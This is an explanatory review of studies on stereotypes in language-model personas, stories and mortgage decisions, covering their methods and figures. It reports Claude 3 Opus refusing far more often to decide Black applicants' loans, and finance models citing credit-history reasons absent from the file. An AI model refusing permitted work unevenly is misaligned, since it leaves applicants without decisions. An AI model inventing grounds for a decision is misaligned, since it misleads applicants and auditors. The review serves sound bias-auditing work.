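*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) tested what five models infer from personality. Each model received the answers to a personality test with 24 yes-or-no questions and had to write a biography and fill in the person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. All five models are now well out of date.

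GPT-4o produced the 826 sets of answers for an earlier study, in which it simulated young people with an average age of about 19, four fifths of them women. The answers describe improbably virtuous people. Six of the questions check whether someone claims to behave perfectly, such as never having cheated at a game, and the average score on these was 5.9 out of 6.

Each model received only the answers and generated personas from the full set ten times, for a total of 8,260 personas per model. The researchers then changed the answers to give everyone the highest score for psychoticism and generated five more sets of personas. The psychoticism scale covers traits such as aggression and disregard for rules, and does not diagnose an illness.

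| Model | White | Black | Women | Non-binary | Non-binary at highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 1% | 91% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0.05% | 26% | 29% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 0% | 22% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Given the original personality answers, GPT-4o produced about four Black people among its 8,260 personas, and Claude and the two Llama models produced none. Only Claude produced a large minority group, with Asian people making up 35 percent of its personas. The typical persona was around 30, lived in a large American city and worked in a field such as accounting, technology or design. This closely resembles the white, educated default that Bombieri and Rospocher found in their survey experiment, so the personality answers seem to have done little to change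 it.

Gender varied far more between models. Given the same answers, GPT-3.5 described 91 percent of people as women, while the smaller Llama model described everyone as a man. Personality can't explain this difference, because all the models received the same personalities.

Amidei and colleagues also tested the highest possible score for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and have changeable moods. The effects were moderate. The share of progressives rose from 35 to 48 percent in GPT-4o's personas and from 9 to 21 percent in Claude's. Several models also produced more women, in line with research that finds higher neuroticism among women. Claude's share of women rose from 88 percent with the original answers to 98 percent, which still exaggerates a modest average difference between women and men.

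The highest psychoticism score raised the share of LGBTQ+ personas from 30 to 94 percent for GPT-4o and from 3 to 99 percent for Claude. The share of Claude's personas who were white fell from 62 to 6 percent, while 82 percent were classed as having other or ambiguous racial descriptions. No model described anyone as conservative. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that connects psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as a sign of antisocial behaviour.

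Another possible explanation is that the test asks whether being in debt would worry the person and whether marriage is old-fashioned and should be abolished. In the paper's sample persona, raising the psychoticism score reversed both answers, along with the answer to a question about taking dangerous drugs. The original persona is Alex Morgan, a heterosexual woman who works as a freelance writer in Boston. After the change, GPT-4o invented Alex Carter, a non-binary artist in Portland who sees marriage as outdated and isn't bothered by debt.

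GPT-4o may therefore have been responding to an unconventional view of marriage rather than to aggression. That would be a different stereotype, but still a stereotype, because many heterosexual people dislike marriage and many gay people want it. Changing one answer at a time would show which answers matter, and would give the first direct evidence of what a model infers from someone's attitude to debt.

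The models that barely changed were not necessarily fairer. Amidei and colleagues had each persona take the personality test again. At the highest psychoticism setting, GPT-3.5's personas scored 3.1 out of 6 and the smaller Llama model's scored 2.8, so these two models had toned down the trait. The larger Llama model is a better comparison with GPT-4o because its personas scored 4.5, close to GPT-4o's 4.8. Only 3 percent of them were LGBTQ+, but 94 percent were men, up from 78 percent, and 80 percent were atheists, up from 2 percent.

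### What a model might infer from a credit score

A limited search found no experiment that gives a model a credit score and examines the character, job or race it invents. In the existing audits that include a score in the prompt, the model makes a loan decision. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), for instance, models set an interest rate based on a prompt containing an applicant's credit score and their race or university.

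*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) has one model read about a situation and guess the race and ethnicity of the person in it, then has another model sort the guesses into categories, including "unknown". An auditor could easily adapt this procedure by replacing the situation with a credit score. However, a model might decline to guess a race from a score of 608 and still choose a name that hints at one when asked to write a profile.

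The auditor would also need to know what a reasonable answer looks like, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of a population and group B makes up 20 percent. A quarter of group A and half of group B have scores below 620. These figures are invented. The share of low scorers who belong to group B is:

P(B | low score) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 33%

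Low scores are twice as common in group B, but two thirds of the people with low scores belong to group A because group A is much larger. A model that put most low scorers in group B would be treating the chance of a low score within a group as the chance that a low scorer belongs to that group.

The sampling temperature also affects the result. Even if the model has learned these figures perfectly, at a temperature of 0.5 only 20 percent of the profiles with a low score will belong to group B, compared with about 6 percent when the prompt gives no score. A low score then makes group B 3.4 times as common, compared with 1.7 times in the population, although group B is underrepresented in both sets of profiles. An auditor would conclude that the model associates low scores with group B too strongly if they reported only the ratio, or too weakly if they reported only the share.

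Some of the test prompts should state an income, because a model may treat a low credit score as a sign of poverty. It might then add the basic education and insecure work that the models in *StereoTales* gave to people with low incomes. If those details disappear when the prompt gives the person a good salary, the model was probably inferring poverty from the score. If the model still describes a well-paid person as careless or unreliable, it is more likely to be inferring character.

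## How the wording of descriptions changes with race

The form at the start described Renee Walker as "a resilient mother of two". Suppose she is a real applicant and her file confirms the children, the divorce, the job and the score of 608. A reader would find no errors in the form, and "resilient" is a compliment. The description could still be part of a stereotype if the same model calls most divorced Black women resilient but describes divorced white women with the same records as organised, funny or fond of hiking.

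The choice of compliment can affect the person described. People are usually called resilient after something has gone wrong, so a loan officer who reads the word may assume the person has had money trouble. An audit that counts jobs, incomes and marital statuses, or sorts stories into fixed attributes as *StereoTales* did, would miss this difference in wording.

### Marked words

Linguists call a form "marked" when it has something added, as most English plurals have an -s. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) apply this idea to people in *Marked Personas*. American texts tend to mention a person's race only if the person isn't white, which makes white the unmarked default. Marked words are those that distinguish descriptions of one group from descriptions of the default group.

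A simple count of words would produce a poor list, because rare words can differ between two sets of texts by accident. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a weighted comparison that also takes account of how common each word is in general. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, later used the same method, and their formula is equivalent to this one:

z = [log((c₁ + p) / (N₁ + P − c₁ − p)) − log((c₂ + p) / (N₂ + P − c₂ − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

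Here c₁ is the number of times a word appears in the marked group's descriptions, and N₁ is the total number of words in them. The same counts for the default group are c₂ and N₂. The word appears p times in a background text of P words, called the prior. Adding the background counts to both groups makes them look more alike, so a word needs a fair number of extra uses in one group to stand out. The denominator is large for rare words, which lowers their scores further.

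In the invented example below, each group's descriptions and the background text contain 10,000 words.

| Word | Black women | White people | Background | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 30 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| family | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0.7 |
| quilting | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

For "resilience", the difference in log-odds is log(40 / 19,960) − log(15 / 19,985) = 0.98. Dividing this by its approximate standard error, √(1/40 + 1/15) = 0.30, gives a score of 3.2. A word counts as distinctive if its score is above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. "Quilting" appears only in the Black women's descriptions, but three uses are too few for it to count as distinctive.

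Cheng and colleagues identify words specific to Black women by comparing personas of Black women with those of white people and with those of men. They keep only the words that distinguish Black women's personas in both comparisons, so a word doesn't make the list merely because the model uses it for all women.

The method has two weaknesses. It tests every word in the texts, so a few will pass the threshold by chance, and words near it are less reliable than those at the top. The auditor also has to decide in advance which group is the default.

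### Marked words in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Cheng and colleagues generated 2,700 personas with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The prompts combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders, as in "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

The words that distinguished white personas were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". For Black personas, the distinguishing words included "strength", "resilience", "community" and "powerful"; for Asian women, "petite", "delicate" and "silky"; and for Latina women, "vibrant", "curves" and "rhythm". "Culture" or "heritage" distinguished several groups' personas, but not those of white people. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour.

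Some of these differences are unavoidable. A prompt that specifies a Black person will produce the word "Black", and hair and skin do differ between groups. Cheng and colleagues also removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, then trained a simple program to guess which group a persona belonged to. It was right 96 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92 percent for GPT-3.5. Words like "blonde" remained in the text and would have helped the program, but differences in appearance do not explain the use of words like "community" or "resilience".

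The same pattern appeared when the models wrote stories about named groups. In stories about white people and men, the only distinctive words besides explicit labels were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian people featured martial arts, and stories about women of colour often featured characters who were "determined" or had "worked hard".

### Self-descriptions by people and by models

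Marked words show that a model describes groups differently, but real people in those groups might describe themselves the same way. To test this, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues surveyed 141 Americans and excluded 15 whose answers looked machine-written. The remaining 126 answered six questions about themselves, their aspirations, defining traits, average day, core values and skills.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to these people. Each model received four prompts for each of the 126 people, which produced 1,512 personas. The first prompt gave only race, the second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. Few other audits combine race with marital status.

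An earlier version of the paper, *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), includes several answers for one participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who had never married and managed engineering projects. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote a persona that mentioned gospel music, "tough love", social justice, natural hair care and Sunday dinners with cousins. Given her full profile, it wrote about engineering, but as a story of resilience in a field where she was often "the only woman and person of color in the room". The woman herself wrote, without mentioning her race, that she was a single parent of five, volunteered as a patient advocate and spent too much time in doctors' offices because of a weak immune system.

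GPT-4o had no information about the children or the illness, but it did have her job and marital status, and it still focused the description on her race.

The pattern holds across the whole set. The table lists some of the most distinctive words for each group, except racial labels that came from the prompt.

| Group | In the models' answers | In people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, community, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, friends, career, tech |
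| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, traditions, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | parents, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | goal, math, patient, language, anime |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz, heritage | technical, science, God, design, freedom |
| White | Midwest, hiking, kids, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, house, children |

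With the full profile, "resilience", "hustle" and "grinding" still marked Black personas, and "roots" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) still marked Hispanic ones. The distinctive words for white personas became more practical, such as "bakery", "clients", "advisor" and "editor". Some occupational words also appeared for Asian personas, along with "Korean" and "parent".

These occupational words may reflect the jobs of a few participants. The study had only 23 white participants, and the models wrote 18 answers from each person's full profile, so a single baker could put "bakery" on the list. The words about heritage are more convincing because they recur at all four prompt levels and in all three models. The comparison was by race only, so it can't show whether the models would have described Renee differently if she were married.

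### How alike the descriptions are

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the answers within each group vary. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Diversity is the average distance between all pairs of answers:

Diversity = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

The cosine, cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The scores below are for prompts that specified only race.

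| Group | Diversity, models | Diversity, people | Novelty, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 0.060 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 0.172 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 0.246 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 0.290 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 0.334 |

People in every group varied about equally, but the models gave white personas considerably more variety than those of any other group. If a designer generated ten Asian customers and ten white ones, the Asian customers would resemble one another more.

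The gap between models and people in this table is less informative because all the Asian personas came from the same short prompt, while the Asian participants were 26 different people. A fairer comparison uses the full profiles, where overall diversity was 1.713 for the models and 1.910 for people. Adding detail to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The novelty score is twice the difference between a group's average distance and that of the whole collection. Ranking the groups in the table from highest to lowest novelty gives the same order as ranking them from least to most varied, so the score adds little to the diversity figures. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues take high novelty as a sign of exaggerated racial themes, but the formula doesn't measure themes.

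The published diversity scores also don't fit the printed formula, which can't give a value much above 1 for a large set of answers. They must have been scaled in some other way, perhaps doubled, but that wouldn't affect the ranking of the groups.

### Whether people also write about their identity

One objection is that many people are proud of their heritage and mention it when they describe themselves. The human answers partly support this. "Native" was a distinctive word in American Indian participants' answers, and some of the distinctive words in Asian participants' answers, such as "math" and "anime", would look like stereotypes if a model had written them.

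Descriptions written by models and by people differ in how much they rely on such topics. According to Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, a person might mention one or two of the topics in the GPT-4o example, but people's answers generally don't include all of them. Participants wrote more about work, parenting, volunteering and health.

The models, however, received an instruction that the participants did not. According to the prompt printed in the earlier version, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues told the models to pretend to be a persona and that the answer "must reflect your persona strongly". A model given only a persona's race and told to reflect it strongly will naturally write about race, so the instruction probably accounts for some of the mentions of heritage in these answers. But the models received the same instruction for white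 personas and wrote about hiking and small towns, so it can't fully explain the difference between groups.

People also stereotype when they imagine being someone else. Cheng and colleagues compared model-written personas with texts from an earlier experiment in which Black and white Americans described themselves, then imagined being Black or white. The descriptions in which people imagined being Black contained the most stereotypes. A model has no experience of race to draw on, so its persona of a Black woman may read more like an outsider's description than one written by a Black woman.

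Cheng and colleagues counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people, and found more of them in the generated personas than in the human-written texts. GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the Black list than its Black personas did. These were mostly words like "tall" and "athletic", which the model used for nearly everyone. Offensive words on the list, such as "criminal" and "lazy", never appeared. A fixed list can therefore miss newer or more polite stereotypes, which is the main reason for using the marked-words method to find the words instead.

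*Stereotypically Yours* describes Liv, an AI profile that Meta presented on Instagram and Facebook as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Liv's posts featured Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, collard greens and fried chicken, and Meta withdrew its AI profiles after critics called Liv a caricature. But removing every cultural reference would not satisfy everyone either. In the study's interviews with 12 users of AI companions, some people who disliked overt racial signals still expected a companion with a racial identity to give culturally distinctive answers. A companion that behaves the same whatever its race may also seem to erase that identity. It is easier to decide to leave cultural references out of a credit profile, because food and music have no bearing on whether somebody repays a loan.

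### Why sentiment scores miss praise that stereotypes

Many audits check for bias with sentiment analysis, in which a program scores a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Cheng and colleagues ran a common program of this kind on their personas, and the scores averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. None of the distinctive words they list had a negative score, so an auditor checking for insults would have passed both models.

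On one of the two sentiment programs used by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, the models' Black and Hispanic personas both averaged 0.81, compared with 0.77 for white personas. Real people's scores were less positive, averaging 0.55 for Black people, 0.48 for Hispanic people and 0.59 for white people. The researchers call this difference between personas and people "benevolent bias" and say it is most pronounced for minorities. It was larger for Hispanic and Black people than for white people, but for Asian people it was only 0.08, less than half the 0.18 for white people.

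Sentiment scores can miss racial differences in wording because they measure how positive a text is, not what it praises. "Renee is resilient" and "Claire is witty" could get the same score. If they do, a model that always calls Black women resilient and white women witty will have the same average score for both groups, even though its descriptions differ by race.

Praise can also be harmful. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. They argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal. In a financial profile, such praise might also imply a hardship that the person never had, for example by saying that a divorced woman is "rebuilding" her finances when she has paid every bill on time.

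Attempts to counter stereotypes can have a similar effect. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only for women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words result from efforts to reduce bias. Describing only women as independent implies that their independence is surprising.

Some tasks produce more positive descriptions than others. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) had versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Nemotron react to news headlines as people of different races, ages and genders. In a check on 558 headlines, the models gave Black personas significantly more negative emotions than white ones in 80 of 92 comparisons. A model might therefore describe a Black woman as vibrant when it writes her self-description but as upset when it writes her reaction to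 the news. An audit of self-descriptions alone would miss the negative emotions.

### Stories that don't mention race

The prompts in these studies all stated a race. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit labels may trigger more stereotypes than names do, because models may have learned to link labels more directly with group traits. If so, stereotypes might fade when the prompt doesn't mention race.

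In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues tested this with 500,000 very short stories from five models available in 2023, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts were about school, work and relationships and described the characters only as American. Half of the prompts were neutral, such as one asking for a story about a student who excels in science. The other half put one character in a stronger position than another, for example by having a star student help a struggling one.

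The models usually gave characters only a first name. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues estimated race from that name, mainly using Florida voter records in which 27 million people report their own race. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each character is counted partly in several racial groups. A character named Sarah, for example, counts as about three quarters white, with the rest divided among other groups.

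For the neutral stories, they divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population:

representation ratio = share of characters / share of population

White characters typically appeared 1.25 to 1.34 times as often as expected from their share of the population, depending on the subject. For the other groups, this ratio ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, and it was lowest for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work.

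For the unequal stories, Shieh and colleagues compared the two roles:

subordination ratio = P(group | weaker role) / P(group | stronger role)

A ratio above 1 means a group appears more often in the weaker role. The calculation also works for single names. The table covers all five models' stories about school.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
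| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Maria was the struggling student in roughly 18 percent of these 75,000 stories, but rarely the star student. The name appeared only 550 times in the neutral stories about school. Latina characters were mostly absent except as people who needed help.

Amari, a name used mainly by Black Americans, is the exception in the table. Only one model, Google's PaLM 2, portrayed Amari as a star student, and it repeated the name many times.

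The study's largest ratios are less reliable than these counts. In their published abstract, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. If a second story had cast him as the star, the ratio would have halved. The direction of the result is clear, but the figure "thousands of times more likely" depends on a handful of stories.

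The ratios also depend on how the researchers handle ambiguous names. When they split every name among racial groups in fractions, Asian women appeared as struggling students 0.45 times as often as they appeared as stars. When they focused on names more strongly linked to Asian people, ChatGPT 4's ratio for Asian women was 173. Names like Sarah probably explain part of the difference, because they belong mostly to white people but add a small fraction to every other group's count.

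In one story by Claude, Jamal is a father of three who has lost his job, and a social worker called Sara arranges groceries and a payment plan with the power company. The man was better off in 66 percent of the 14,282 stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances.

The wording can also be kind. In PaLM 2's story about a software company, which contains nothing negative, Priya is a new employee from India who is "grateful" for John's help and soon becomes a valuable member of the team. But in the stories about work, Priya appeared 490 times in the weaker role and never in the stronger one, so any gratitude went from her to the other character.

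All five models are several generations old, and newer ones may give their characters fairer roles. But models still invent settings from names. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that four models consistently placed characters with Black African names in townships or on the edges of cities. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only the name Sioux McKenna, it wrote about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, the same prompt produced a South African education researcher in Makhanda, which was much closer to the truth.

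## How race changes a model's judgement of the same financial record

If Renee Walker's bank supplies her income, debts and credit score from its own records and asks a model only whether to lend to her, the model has no financial details to invent. Any effect of her race then has to appear in the model's judgement, for example as a refusal, a higher interest rate or an extra reason for turning her down.

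Four audits have tested how models judge loan applications when the applicant's finances stay the same but their race, or a proxy for it, changes. Three found that models mostly treated Black applicants or minority neighbourhoods worse. The fourth, which tested the newest models, found that most of them rated Black applicants slightly higher. None of the four varied marital status.

### Race as one line of a mortgage application

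*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so the team assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790. Each application appeared once with every combination of score and stated race, Black or white, for a total of 6,000 prompts. Each prompt also listed income, state, loan amount, property value, the loan as a share of the property's value, and debt payments as a share of income. The model had to approve or refuse the loan and pick an interest rate between 3 and 10 percent.

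GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, approved 96 percent of the white versions and 87 percent of the Black ones. It also gave Black applicants interest rates that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher on average. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a score of 654, Bowen and colleagues estimate a gap of 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 47 basis points in interest. On an average loan of $334,000, that extra interest would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

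Hispanic applicants also did worse than applicants whose race the prompt didn't mention, but the gap was much smaller than it was for Black applicants. GPT-4 Turbo treated 70-year-olds slightly worse than 30-year-olds and showed no significant difference between men and women.

The team then ran the same prompts on seven other models available in April 2024. The last column below converts each interest gap into the fall in credit score that would raise the rate by the same amount.

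| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants, basis points | Same effect as a fall in credit score of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 | 16 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 | 17 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 | 14 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 | 34 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 | 32 points |
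| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 | 27 points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 | 7 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 | 31 points |

All eight models charged Black applicants more, but three of them approved Black and white applicants at nearly the same rate. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant. Its refusals often included a statement that race should not be a factor in lending. A bank using it would therefore have lacked decisions far more often for Black applicants than for white ones.

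Because real loan files rarely state race so plainly, Bowen and colleagues replaced the race field with a name, using only names that more than 80 percent of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and charged them interest rates 10 basis points higher. When the prompt gave a city instead of a name, the model charged 6 basis points more in the city with the largest Black share of the population in each state than in the city with the smallest, but approvals did not differ significantly. These penalties were much smaller than the penalty when the prompt stated that the applicant was Black.

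### The gap in credit score points

A conversion into credit score points makes the effect of race easier to picture:

equivalent = (effect of race / effect of one standard deviation of credit score) × standard deviation

For GPT-4 Turbo, a credit score about 61 points higher (one standard deviation of the three assigned scores) raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, while being Black lowered it by 8.5. A Black applicant would therefore need a score about 120 points higher (8.5 / 4.3 × 61) to offset the lower approval rate, and about 30 points higher to offset the difference in interest rates.

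*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the study, gives the 120 points for GPT-4 Turbo in its introduction. The introduction of the 2025 version instead gives 52 points, the average across models. The GPT-4 Turbo result is unchanged in the body of the 2025 version, and *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a January 2026 conference, repeats it.

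The average of 52 can cover only seven models, because Llama 3 8B approved every application and so has no equivalent for approvals. The published estimates imply values from about zero for GPT-4 to 120 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the average doesn't describe any particular model very well.

The 120-point figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the conversion assumes that a higher score helps everyone equally. GPT-4 Turbo's approvals depended on the score much more for Black applicants than for white ones. An extra 61 points raised approvals by 6.7 percentage points for Black applicants and by only 1.9 for white applicants. If the conversion used only the figure for white applicants, the effect of race would equal a fall of about 270 points, which is more than the whole range tested. That number is so large partly because the score had little effect on whether GPT-4 Turbo approved white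 applicants.

Estimates based on interest rates are steadier. For GPT-4 Turbo, the equivalent is about 34 points when white applicants are the comparison group and about 29 when Black applicants are. The average across all eight models, about 22 points, is probably the fairest single summary of the study.

In July 2024, three months after the main test, Bowen and colleagues sent the original prompts to GPT-4 Turbo again with the same settings. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the interest gap from 35 to 44 basis points. They suggest that the model behind the service may have changed or that chance played a part, but they couldn't tell which.

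### Whether the penalty reflects repayment

Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the higher rates reflected a real difference in risk. They matched 1,000 mortgages that lenders had approved in 2022 to records of the borrowers' actual credit scores and later payments. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo gave Black borrowers rates 30 basis points higher on average. Among borrowers with similar scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, the difference was 5.5 basis points and no longer significant. When the prompt stated the borrower's real race, the difference among similar borrowers was 43 basis points.

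Black borrowers in this sample did not fall behind on payments significantly more often than other borrowers. The team therefore argues that the penalty is unlikely to maximise a lender's profit and may involve something like animus.

The evidence on repayment is too thin to settle this. About 10 percent of all borrowers fell behind, and given the margin of error, the true rate for Black borrowers could be anywhere from 7 points lower to 9 points higher than for others. The sample also leaves out applicants whom lenders refused. Bakker and colleagues, with far more data, found that Black Americans fall behind on debts more often than white Americans with the same credit score. The model may have learned a crude version of that pattern as well as a prejudice.

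### Credit scores from 500 to 850

Renee's score of 608 is below the lowest one that Bowen and colleagues tested. Cook and Kazinnik tested a wider range of scores in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, using five open models from 2024. In a short prompt, they described a Black or white man who walks into a bank for a loan, gave his credit score and asked for either a decision or an interest rate. They restricted the model's output to a number or a yes or no, so it could not refuse to answer.

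Mistral 7B offered Black men with credit scores below 600 higher interest rates than white men, though the gap mostly closed above 650. But the model was also more confident about approving Black men with low scores than white men with the same scores. Auditors would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured, depending on whether they asked only about approval or only about interest rates.

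Cook and Kazinnik modelled 197 simulated applicants on real mortgage data and used a longer prompt that added each applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio. They also tried replacing race with a proxy, a degree from either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where almost all students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The table shows how much extra interest Black applicants or Howard graduates paid, in basis points. A negative number means they paid less.

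| Model | Race stated, score only | Race stated, fuller finances | University, score only | University, fuller finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

When given applicants' race and fuller financial details, all five models set higher interest rates for Black applicants. Four of the gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study of real mortgages had found after accounting for similar factors. Compared with providing a credit score as the only financial information, the extra detail reduced the gap for two models, increased it for two others and reversed it for Command R, which had favoured Black applicants by almost a percentage point.

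These averages can hide large differences for a few people. Llama 3.1 70B gave the two versions of an applicant different rates in only 17 percent of pairs, so most Black applicants would have paid nothing extra. For the average over all pairs to reach 32 basis points, the gap in that 17 percent must have averaged nearly two percentage points.

The university comparison changes religion as well as race, so it has the same weakness as the list of white names that led models to invent rabbis. A comparison between Howard and a mostly white university with no religious affiliation would be easier to interpret.

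Cook and Kazinnik also told the model that it was a Black, white or Latino loan officer. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 37 basis points less than white applicants when it was a Black officer, and 31 basis points more when it was a white officer. Command R's results are harder to explain, because as either a Black or a white officer it penalised Black applicants under the short prompt and white applicants under the longer one, the reverse of its results in the table above. As a Black officer with the longer prompt, it charged white applicants 174 basis points more than Black applicants. Either a few words about the officer can reverse the gap, or one set of results has the wrong sign.

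### Neighbourhoods and reasons for refusal

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasons that models give as well as their decisions. Refused applicants need those reasons to fix the problem or dispute a mistake. The researchers built 8,373 pairs from real 2023 mortgage applications that lenders had refused in five states. One version in each pair kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which was majority Black, majority Hispanic or at least 30 percent Asian. The other placed the applicant in a neighbourhood of the same metropolitan area that had a similar income level and was at least 70 percent white.

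The prompt gave the applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio, along with the neighbourhood's minority share of the population and its income relative to the metropolitan area. It did not state the applicant's race. The model then approved or refused the loan and, if it refused, chose from the nine standard reasons that American lenders report.

Llama 3.1 8B refused applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often than those from white neighbourhoods in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points in New York, where it refused 54.7 percent of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 percent of the versions from white ones. A version of Llama adapted for finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen 2.5 7B had smaller ones in 11. Mistral 7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate in almost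 every combination.

Mistral's reasons did differ, though. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white one. It chose "Other" for 51.3 percent of the minority versions but only 7.7 percent of the white ones. An audit of decisions alone would have missed these differences. "Other" is also the least useful reason for an applicant, because it gives them nothing to correct or dispute. US rules require lenders to state specific reasons.

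Some of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the file. Llama 3.1 8B cited collateral, meaning the property that secures the loan, for 39.7 percent of the minority versions in the same New York group and 25.4 percent of the white ones, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The finance model cited credit history for 52.6 percent of refused applicants in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, compared with 45.9 percent when the prompt placed the same applicants in white neighbourhoods. The prompt contained no credit history, so the model was in effect making up bad credit records.

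Agarwal and colleagues compared the models' reasons with those the real lenders gave. They divided the number of reasons that a model and a lender shared by the total number of distinct reasons the two gave. This score averaged between 0.21 and 0.40, so the models mostly disagreed with the lenders. Three of the four models agreed with the lenders slightly less on the minority version, which was the application the lenders had actually seen. The models were therefore probably not copying the lenders' reasoning when they added reasons for minority neighbourhoods.

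The gaps may be larger than a lender's system would produce. All four models are small and old, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they received neither a credit score nor an employment history, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The sample contains only applications that a lender refused, and Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps among weak applications. The prompt also gave the minority share of the population as a number, which is a much stronger hint than an address.

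Part of the gap could also come from neighbourhood income if the white neighbourhoods were usually a little richer. Agarwal and colleagues chose the white neighbourhood with the closest income, but accepted differences of up to 10 percent. They could measure the effect of income by pairing two white neighbourhoods whose incomes differ by the same amount.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

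Bowen and colleagues added the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions they gave GPT-4 Turbo. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. Black applicants were approved more often and paid lower rates, while white applicants kept their approval rate and paid slightly less.

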